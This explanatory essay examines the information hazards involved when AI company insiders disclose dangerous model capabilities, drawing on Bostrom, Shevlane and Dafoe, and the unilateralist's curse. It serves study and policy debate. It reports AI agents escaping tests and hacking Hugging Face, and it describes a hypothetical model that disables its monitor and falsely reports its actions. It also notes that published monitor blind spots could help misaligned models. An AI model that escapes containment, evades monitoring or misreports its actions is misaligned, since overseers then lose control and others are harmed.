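# Information hazards when insiders disclose dangerous AI capabilities

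## What can an insider reveal, and when is it an information hazard?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from the spread of true information. AI companies face this risk because insiders learn what a new model can do before the public does. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or outside tester with non-public knowledge of an AI developer's work. Some of what insiders learn concerns dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause mass harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts outside human control. Disclosing such a capability may help others prepare for it, but it may also help people who would misuse it.

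Suppose an employee of a frontier developer reads the results of a routine test on an unreleased model. Testers told the model to break into twenty well-defended practice networks, and it got into fourteen without help. The best model on the market gets into two. Perhaps forty people at the company have seen the results, and the managers have not decided what to do. Nobody who runs a hospital or a power grid knows about the results, and the employee thinks those people should. She could tell a journalist only that she is worried, or she could pass on the test results or the training code. These disclosures differ greatly in what a criminal, a rival company or a hospital could do with them.

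### Bostrom's definition and types

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm. The definition excludes false rumours, even damaging ones. An information hazard is a risk, so the harm need not occur. For example, the research group Convergence Analysis notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group prefers the phrase "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise the term would apply to all of biology.

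Bostrom catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. So the employee may be right to publish her test results even if they are an information hazard. That depends on whether attackers gain more from the results than defenders, the people who could reduce the harm if they knew about it.

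Bostrom's catalogue has about thirty categories, by William Bradshaw's count in *Information hazards* (2020). Bradshaw adds that everyone who studies the subject seems to end up with their own typology. This section needs only five of Bostrom's categories, three of which describe the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. Bostrom also put existence proofs in this category, because a group that knows somebody has already built something is more likely to succeed in building it too.

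An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public. An adversary has to search among many ways to do harm, and anyone who points out an especially potent one shortens that search. For instance, a country that constantly talks about defending itself against viruses gives its enemies reason to think that viruses are a promising weapon.

The remaining two categories describe who gains. In an enemy hazard, an actual or potential enemy learns something that makes him a greater threat. In a competitiveness hazard, a competitor grows stronger at someone else's expense, even if nobody intends harm. Bostrom's example is a rival job applicant who knew more and got the job. Any form of hazard can have any of these effects, and sometimes several at once. For example, a single training script can be a data hazard in form and both an enemy hazard and a competitiveness hazard in effect.

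Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is valuable and works harder on it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI company that responds to a former employee's vague remark with lawyers and takedown demands may reveal more than the remark did. Insiders can make the same mistake. Saying "I have seen something so dangerous that I cannot describe it" invites people to guess, and if only a few capabilities fit, someone will guess correctly.

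### Five levels of disclosure

The employee's options run from saying almost nothing to handing over everything.

| What she discloses | In the hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| A bare alarm | "My employer has a model that frightens me, and I don't think it should go on sale." |
| The existence of a capability | "The model can break into well-defended networks on its own." |
| Its measured size | "It got into fourteen test networks out of twenty. The best model on sale gets into two." |
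| The general approach | "The jump came from a new way of training, on a model no bigger than the last one." |
| The working method, code or weights | The training recipe, the software, or the file that contains the model itself |

A bare alarm is of little use to anyone. A criminal learns that one company has something worth stealing, which is a mild attention hazard, and a rival learns about as much. Defenders can't do much with it either, since a hospital, for example, still doesn't know what to fix. In November 2026, more than two dozen people warned the news site Axios about hard-to-control models, as Madison Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Their warnings were close to bare alarms.

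An insider who names the capability creates an idea hazard by revealing that it is possible. Rival developers and government laboratories can use this information because they have the means to pursue the same capability. Criminals mostly lack those means, though some may try to get the capability from models they can already use.

In March 2026, the developer Anthropic made a disclosure of this kind by accident. It left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable store, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026). Its publishing software makes uploads public unless someone changes a setting. In one of the files, a draft blog post, the company described an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The passages Nolan reported contain no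 technical instructions, but a rival could learn from them that such a model existed, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing one. This probably revealed less than it seems to, because another frontier developer, OpenAI, had released a model in February that it rated "high capability" for cybersecurity. Defenders could also benefit from the leak, because Anthropic wrote in the draft that it planned to give organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code before similar models spread.

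A figure such as fourteen networks against two shows a rival how far behind it is, as well as that the capability exists, and helps it work out how much spending the gap might justify. The disclosure is still an idea hazard in form, but it is now a greater competitiveness hazard. It also lets governments judge how urgent the matter is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off for models that developers use inside their own companies. It argues that benchmark scores would let outsiders spot sudden jumps in capability, but that figures showing a large shift of computing power towards internal models could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. It recommends publishing rounded or high-level summaries and giving the exact figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality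 agreements.

Charnock and colleagues singled out four of the disclosures they considered as offering large benefits at minimal risk to companies. One is a broad account of how internal models differ from public ones, including any leap in hacking ability. They based this judgement on reasoning and did not test how rivals react. Still, Anthropic's conduct is consistent with that judgement, since the company published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing the model.

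The general approach is a more serious idea hazard, because it narrows the search for anyone trying to repeat the result. Charnock and colleagues have a related worry that a developer could give away proprietary workflows by describing where in its training process it uses its own models. If the approach involves training, only the few companies and states with large data centres and the staff to run them can use it. But if the employee's model gets its skill from clever prompting, or from ordinary software tools that the testers attached, a very large number of people could use the disclosure, because anyone with a laptop could try the same thing on a model already on sale.

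Working methods, code and weights are data hazards. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the right hardware can run the model. Recipients don't have to rediscover anything, and nobody can recall a copied file. Criminals and hostile states could use this material as readily as rival companies could, and defenders seldom need it. The hospital's software suppliers want a list of the flaws that the model found, but they can write the fixes without the weights. The list is also a data hazard until they have fixed the flaws.

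How much a disclosure reveals is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). Source code is among the most revealing things that can be disclosed, yet the workings of a commercial product mainly interest competitors. A single sentence describing a gap in a safeguard can be more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues argue that general accounts of how a developer trains its models to behave will seldom expose a weakness, while details of specific monitoring systems might. An insider who wants to prove that the safeguards are poor will be tempted to disclose those details.

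### Misuse and loss of control

In the hypothetical case, the harm comes through people who obtain the model, or build one like it, and break into networks. If the test results instead showed the model switching off the program that monitors it and writing a false account of what it did, harm could follow without any person intending it.

Californian officials and lawmakers treat loss of control over AI and AI help for novices seeking weapons of mass destruction as different dangers. The state's expert working group, in a passage that the California State Senate quotes, names them as two concerns, with growing evidence for both. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, requires reports of certain incidents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer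 to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside any test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A warning about a capability that people could misuse also reaches people who want to misuse it, and each extra detail may help them. The defenders are fairly specific people, such as software makers and hospital technicians, so it makes sense to tell them a lot and the public less. News that a developer can't control its own model is much less useful to a criminal, who doesn't have the model and might not want it. The people who can act on that news are the company's board, regulators and other developers training similar systems. They need to know what the model did, under what conditions, and how anyone noticed, and withholding those details from them protects hardly anybody.

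However, a warning about loss of control can also show that a capability for misuse exists. A model that can hack its way out of its test environment would be useful to a criminal. Rivals may take "too powerful to control" as evidence that the developer's training method works very well. Charnock and colleagues mention that details of safeguards could help misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, to evade those safeguards. Developers train models on text from the internet, which could include a published description of a monitor's blind spot. In a warning about loss of control, it is therefore mostly safe to describe the model's behaviour in public, but better to withhold details of the blind spot.

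### Public hazard and company secret

Besides the Mythos draft, Anthropic's unsecured files included a plan for an invitation-only retreat for the heads of European companies, part of a sales drive, and a document whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The draft was relevant to the security of anyone who uses a computer. The retreat was a commercial matter, and the employee's leave was private.

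Bostrom's categories of information hazard include harms to companies as well as dangers to the public. He counts the loss of intellectual property to another firm as a special case of competitiveness hazard, and damage to reputation, which can cost a firm billions of dollars, as a separate category called embarrassment hazard. His definition does not specify who suffers the harm, so a company that calls the leak of an awkward email an information hazard is using the term correctly, even if the public would not benefit from keeping the email secret.

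The same managers usually decide what to withhold as an information hazard and what to withhold for commercial reasons. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities and risks while taking care to minimise information hazards and "to protect commercially sensitive information". Both aims are reasonable, but a reader who finds a gap in the published document can't tell which one explains it.

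California's law deals with part of this problem. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes summaries of the risks from models in internal use as confidential and available only to a state office. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in discussing whistleblowers, lists the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of information against safety and security as separate interests to manage.

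Many of the risks that Charnock and colleagues list would affect only the developer, such as bad press over weak oversight or a rival learning its research strategy. Others would affect everybody, chiefly a faster race between developers and attackers learning how to get round safeguards. A company's interests can also influence outside testers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions. It stands by its conclusions,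 and nothing in its account suggests that it concealed a danger. Even so, Bostrom seems right in his general warning that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders plead for secrecy.

If an insider reveals evidence of danger to the public and shareholders lose money, their loss is no sign that the disclosure put anyone in danger. On the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell in early trading below their initial public offering price, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Nothing shows that the report caused the fall. But evidence of danger to the public is also relevant to investors, since Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus.

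A rough way to separate harm to the company from harm to the public is to ask whether anyone would still be worse off if the company lost no customers, kept its lead and kept its reputation. Leaking the weights of the employee's model would still harm people, because criminals could run it, but leaking an email in which a manager calls the test results inconvenient would not. The training approach is harder to classify. Its loss to a rival is a competitiveness hazard for the company, but the public could also be harmed if the rival is careless or if the capability reaches everyone sooner. Bostrom uses a separate term, development hazard, for the risk that a technology will cause severe accidents or invite widespread abuse, regardless of competition. A developer that objects to a disclosure on this ground may be right, even though it also has an obvious commercial motive.

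## How can the benefit and the harm of a disclosure be compared?

To judge whether a disclosure will do more good than harm, an insider has to estimate how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks that estimate into smaller questions. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote for researchers deciding what to publish, after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this practice suits AI research in general, and their questions help explain why.

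### What attackers gain

Attackers gain little from a disclosure if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Some attackers could make the discovery themselves, and others could get it from them, so the gain depends on who has the necessary skill and money and how freely attackers share what they know. In the hypothetical case of the hacking model, a foreign intelligence service with its own AI researchers might reach the same result within months, while a criminal gang that relies on commercial models might wait for years. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against considering only the most capable attackers. Many weaker groups would need the disclosure even if a state did not.

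Researchers often justify publishing by arguing that somebody else is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten research groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, the result gets published even if all ten would rather have withheld it. The forty colleagues who have seen the employee's test results could each justify a leak in the same way. But the rule seems too strict when the later disclosure doesn't depend on this reasoning. If the company will launch the model next week and publish the scores with it, an employee who reveals them today gives attackers one extra week, and she can fairly take that into account.

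Attackers also have to find the knowledge, understand it and apply it. A front-page story reaches people who would never open a technical appendix. The risk is greater if the disclosure contains everything attackers need than if they must still invest heavily in equipment and skills. Sometimes they can also use defensive knowledge, since the design of a detector shows how to avoid it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. They found that if someone ran Grover's articles through their detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to catch, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as one reason not to make such detectors freely available.

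A disclosure therefore makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone extends higher if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because then even a very strong laboratory benefits. It extends lower if the disclosure is something like a ready-made attack program, which takes hardly any expertise to run.

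A single disclosure can have several such zones. If the employee revealed the idea behind the new training method, she would mainly help strong laboratories that had nearly found it themselves. Code would help weaker groups more than strong ones, which could write their own from a good description. The weights would help people who know how to run a model but can't afford to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe worked this out by reasoning and didn't measure who falls into each zone, so an insider has to guess which zone real rivals and gangs are in.

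Other people may also turn a published idea into easy-to-use tools that let less capable attackers exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the whole family of methods that may follow from a result. Some people objected to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, arguing that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful in a disinformation campaign. Less than a year later, when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, newer models were already becoming easier to steer.

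### What defenders gain

A warning is redundant if defenders already know about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that this is likely when there is a single, obvious way to misuse a technology, and unlikely when there are many hidden weaknesses and the warning identifies one of them. A hospital's technicians will have heard that AI can help hackers, but they may not know that a model can now get past their login system. Some defenders are also better placed than any attacker to discover dangers themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on countering misuse of its platform.

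Defenders who learn of a new danger still need people and money to work on it. An insider should therefore ask how many more people would start looking for a solution because of her disclosure. If none would, the disclosure makes defenders aware of the danger but does little to help them address it.

For a disclosure to help people protect themselves, there also has to be a solution. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of how a system works. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the quarrel as a culture clash, because Blaze came from computer security, where a fix usually follows disclosure.

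Even when a remedy exists, it has to reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but somebody has to replace each lock by hand. Remedies that require people to change their habits can be slower still. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, a useful habit that few would want to give up. Software might detect the fake, but a telephone company that used it would have to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computing and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations.

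Because AI often imitates people, Shevlane and Dafoe expected many of its misuses to exploit social habits like this one. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their reasoning counts less against disclosing a model that breaks into networks, because such a model mostly exploits software flaws, which makers can often fix within weeks. The employee's case is therefore closer to computer security than to the faked telephone call.

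The size of the possible harm affects how much an insider's decision matters, but it doesn't by itself show whether she should disclose the capability. Shevlane and Dafoe treat it as a multiplier, so higher stakes make a helpful disclosure more valuable and a harmful one worse.

### Counting months of exposure

An invented example shows how some of these factors combine. An insider learns of a dangerous capability at month 0 and can stay silent, tell everybody, or tell only the defenders. The example measures harm by exposure, the number of months in which attackers have the capability and defenders have no remedy. Uninformed defenders start work on a remedy when attackers get the capability, because the first attacks alert them.

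In case A, a remedy takes 4 months. Attackers will get the capability at month 6 if they hear nothing about it, or at month 3 if they learn that it exists. In case B, nobody finds a remedy during the 60 months the example covers. Attackers will get the capability at month 36 if they hear nothing about it, or at month 6 if they learn that it exists.

| Who is told at month 0 | Exposure in case A | Exposure in case B |
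|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months (months 6 to 10) | 24 months (months 36 to 60) |
| Everybody | 1 month (months 3 to 4) | 54 months (months 6 to 60) |
| Defenders only | 0 months | 24 months (months 36 to 60) |

Silence works badly in case A because the defenders lose six months of working time. A public disclosure speeds up the attackers, but the defenders start at once and finish only a month after the attackers. If only the defenders know, they finish at month 4, with two months to spare.

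In case B the defenders cannot use their early start. A public disclosure brings the attacks forward by 30 months, and the loss would still be 30 months over any longer period without a remedy. Telling only the defenders achieves no more than silence, because a private warning helps only if someone can act on it. If one of them leaked the secret immediately, exposure would rise from 24 months to 54.

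The result in case A also depends on when the defenders would have started without a warning and how long the remedy takes to install. Suppose they had suspected the danger and would have started work at month 2 anyway. They would then have finished at month 6, just as the attackers arrived, so silence would have led to no exposure and public disclosure to a month of it. Or suppose the remedy takes four months to write and another twelve to install everywhere. Exposure is then 16 months under silence, 13 if everybody knows and 10 if only the defenders know. The warning shortens exposure by at least as much as before, but most of the exposure remains.

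The example treats every month as equally bad, but in reality some are worse than others. One month in which thousands of criminals have a capability may be worse than a year in which a single cautious government has it. An insider would also have to guess all of the dates. Even with rough guesses, she would see which date matters most, and in both cases it is the date of the remedy.

### What the framework leaves out

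Shevlane and Dafoe limited their analysis to deliberate misuse of a technology. They left out careless use, unsafe defects and what they call structural risks, such as unemployment or military instability as a technology spreads. They also left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, including economic growth, scientific progress and greater civilian control over science. By their own account, the framework therefore can't settle whether to publish, and even a disclosure that does net harm to security may be worth making for its other benefits.

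One of those other benefits, accountability, matters a good deal to insiders. Shevlane and Dafoe mention that openness lets outsiders see some of the projects inside AI laboratories, which they need to do to hold the laboratories to account. A disclosure could show that a company had misled its regulator even if it didn't help any defender fix anything.

Because the framework is limited to deliberate misuse, it also does not cover warnings about loss of control, where there may be no attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their questions could be adapted to unintended harm by replacing the attackers with people who use the technology negligently or who put other goals ahead of safety. They note an important difference, which is that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, a key remedy is to fix the defect, and researchers can delay publication until they have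 done so.

When an insider warns about loss of control, the party that might be negligent is often the insider's own employer. The employer already has the model, so silence doesn't keep it from a negligent actor or delay the danger as it did in the invented example. The employer is also the defender best able to fix the model, and the warning can affect whether the board or a regulator makes it stop and do so. Disclosure still carries some risk, because a rival might copy the training method and inherit the defect. A rival might also hurry because it thinks it is behind, but that is a structural risk, which Shevlane and Dafoe set aside. On the factors they do count, the case for disclosure is usually stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

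### The unilateralist's curse

An insider who has considered all this carefully may still be wrong, and she is probably not the only person considering it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people could each take some step alone, and all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether the step is a good idea. The person most optimistic about the step then decides for the whole group. In the 1850s, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

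Bostrom and colleagues used a simple model to show how strong this effect is. Suppose a disclosure has a true value of −1, meaning that it would do more harm than good. The insiders can't observe this value, so each of them estimates it and discloses if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so an insider is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

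An insider discloses wrongly only if they overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens with a probability of 0.16. If *p* is that probability and *N* insiders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them discloses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance is 0.58 for five insiders, 0.82 for ten, and above 0.99 for the forty people who have seen the test results in the hypothetical case. None of them needs to be reckless or selfish. Their average estimate is likely to be about right, but whether anyone discloses depends on the highest estimate, which is nearly always too high among forty people.

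The model probably overstates the danger inside a single company, because it assumes that insiders make their mistakes independently. Forty people who have read and discussed the same test report will share many mistakes. If they all made the same error, the chance of a leak would be 0.16, as it is for one person. Other features of real groups increase the danger. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, points out that people who judge less reliably, or who are less averse to risk, are more likely to act.

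### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it. Under the principle, people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias.

The simplest way to compare the benefit and the harm is for the people involved to share what they know and discuss it. But when the dispute is about whether to spread information, the discussion can itself spread it. This is less of a problem inside an AI company, since colleagues who have all seen the same results can discuss them without informing anyone new, though they may still disagree afterwards.

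An insider who can't consult anyone can adjust her own estimate. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else who could disclose has decided against it, so she should estimate the disclosure's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic of the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high her initial estimate should be before she acts, further assuming that the true values of such actions are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should proceed if her estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

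The higher bar prevents many harmful disclosures and few beneficial ones. It lowers the chance that at least one of four insiders discloses from about 0.50 to 0.09 if the disclosure is worth −1, but only from above 0.99 to 0.94 if it is worth +1. Bostrom and colleagues accept that hardly anyone could do such calculations in real life, where values seldom come as numbers. Most people could follow a rougher rule, which is to act alone only when the benefit seems large. An insider should also ask why her colleagues have kept quiet. If they are afraid of losing their jobs, their silence is poor evidence that they think disclosure would be harmful.

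Under the remaining approach, each person may believe what she likes but lets the group, or someone with authority, decide what to do. Its slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". People could follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because only one person's errors would then count, though they don't expect anyone to adopt this rule.

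In the same model, the chance that a disclosure goes ahead depends heavily on how many people have to agree. These are the chances when five people judge it independently.

| Rule among five people | If it is worth −1 | If it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can disclose | 0.58 | above 0.99 |
| Two must agree | 0.18 | above 0.99 |
| Three must agree (a majority) | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| All five must agree | below 0.01 | 0.42 |

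An insider who discloses only after one colleague independently agrees with her avoids most harmful disclosures and loses almost none of the good ones. But she learns very little from the colleague's agreement if she picks the friend most likely to say yes, or argues until he gives in.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so an imagined vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might properly include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers released. They add that people may remember the lone actors who turned out to be right and forget the others.

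A commenter on a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, gives what seems a better answer. The unilateralist's curse model assumes that everybody is trying to serve the common good, but many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed. The same doubt applies to an AI company's staff if their pay depends on selling the AI model. Their votes would partly reflect how much they would lose from the disclosure, so the employee would do better to consult someone with less to lose.

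### When managers can block a warning

In the last row of the table, a company sends out a warning only if five managers all approve it. Even if the warning is worth +1 and each manager wants only what is best for the public, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 0.58, the same as the chance that at least one of five insiders leaks something harmful. Bostrom and colleagues include such vetoes in the unilateralist's curse and call them "formally equivalent" to lone action with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

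The remedy is also reversed, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*: people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefit. A manager with a veto should therefore approve a warning she considers slightly harmful, because her veto matters only when all the others have approved it. A company applies only half of the argument if it cites the curse to discourage leaks but lets any one of five managers stop an official warning.

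The two biases don't cancel out, so a company can issue too few good warnings and suffer too many harmful leaks at the same time. Vetoes stop official warnings, which several people have checked and could have stripped of dangerous details, but they don't stop a lone employee from sending a file to a journalist.

It is hard to know which bias is stronger in practice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle would make that bias worse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that groups normally have this bias, since loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back. It also argues that anyone who wants to prevent an action should point to a specific harm instead of appealing to a general rule. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are one way to identify such a harm.

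In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants had to decide whether to impose a risky event on everyone when others with the same goal might know more. They usually acted too often, as the curse predicts. But they were more cautious when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high, because people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. Insiders at an AI company are often in that position. The experiments used hypothetical scenarios or economic games, so participants didn't face threats such as dismissal or a lawsuit, as a real insider might. Those threats would presumably hold people back further.

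Armstrong thinks the curse is often less harmful than the model implies, because institutions catch many mistakes later. For example, a chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug should still pass it on for testing, because the tests are meant to find side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. His point about later checks also helps to compare kinds of disclosure. If an insider raises a vague alarm, journalists and regulators can investigate and may find that she was mistaken. If she publishes the weights, nobody can correct the error afterwards, so she has much more reason to get a second opinion first.

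## What does a public warning achieve, and how much must it reveal to be believed?

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that AI companies know much about their systems' abilities and risks that nobody else knows, and have little obligation to share it. They also argued that as long as governments provide no effective oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) quotes the signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while no law yet covers many of the risks that worried them.

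The signatories wanted companies to accept open criticism from staff as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected, and they agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company had set up an adequate way to report concerns anonymously to its board, regulators and an independent expert body, staff would use it first. If that failed, companies should not punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks. The letter contains no separate rule for details that would help attackers. Under its terms, the employee in the hypothetical case might eventually be free to publish her test results, but she would have to decide for herself whether to leave out the flaws the model found.

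Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter after leaving OpenAI, took the argument further in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Kokotajlo expected a company close to building it to keep its progress quiet. The company's staff would then have to keep the system under control without help from most of the scientists who could spot their mistakes. A few executives, perhaps with a few officials, would also gain enormous power before anyone else knew to object. He doubted that secrecy would stop foreign governments from learning about the work through spies, so it would mostly keep the public from knowing. He was still asking the industry for more transparency when he testified to the New York City Council in October 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI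 researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

Governments also have reason to want early information, because they cannot restrain AI development they don't know about. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state needs much the same ability to monitor AI training whether it wants to halt, slow or steer development. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, most of which are in a small number of large data centres, while running the finished model takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone with access can copy it, and a company that deleted it might be unable to convince other states that no copies survived. A warning is therefore much more useful before training than after it. Barnett's plan relies on tracking chips and inspecting data centres. A leak cannot replace either, but an insider can tell a government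 that there is something to look for.

### How a warning could reduce the danger

After a public warning, outside experts can check whether the insider is right. The hypothetical employee's colleagues may be alarmed that the model got into fourteen of twenty practice networks. A security specialist who works with hospitals might know that real networks are much harder or much easier to enter, which people who have seen only the practice networks can't judge.

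A public warning gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the open internet through a software flaw, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The attack began about six weeks later, on 11 July. If someone had warned the public in May, Hugging Face and similar companies could have spent those weeks replacing exposed passwords and watching for intruders. OpenAI was better placed to act than any of them, and it has conceded that the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A public warning would have told OpenAI little it didn't already know, but it would have made those signals harder to ignore.

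Legislators have responded to both company disclosures and personal warnings. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, 51 House Democrats signed letters demanding an explanation and calling for hearings, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. That week, one House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

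Coxon repeated his warning at the New York City Council's hearing in October, where four AI companies also testified under oath. Public alarm helped bring about the hearing, but Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Boston 25 News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* reports that the council was considering bills that would make companies disclose more about their AI tools and give whistleblowers a share of fines, and describes Congress as inactive at that point.

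A company that has told nobody about a problem can also postpone dealing with it indefinitely. Once the problem is public, customers and journalists start asking what the company has done about it. After Coxon's resignation, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both endorsed the idea of "pacing" frontier research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It's hard to know how much Coxon influenced them, because a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack had come out only days before he resigned, and they had other reasons to worry.

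### Secrecy as a pretext

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain that the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even if they relied only on public facts. Such a ban protects no secrets and mainly serves to protect the company's reputation, whereas a ban on revealing a training method can protect the public as well as the company, because the method may be a data hazard.

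OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. The law did not change, however, so another developer could still offer its staff a similar contract. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet even if she would win.

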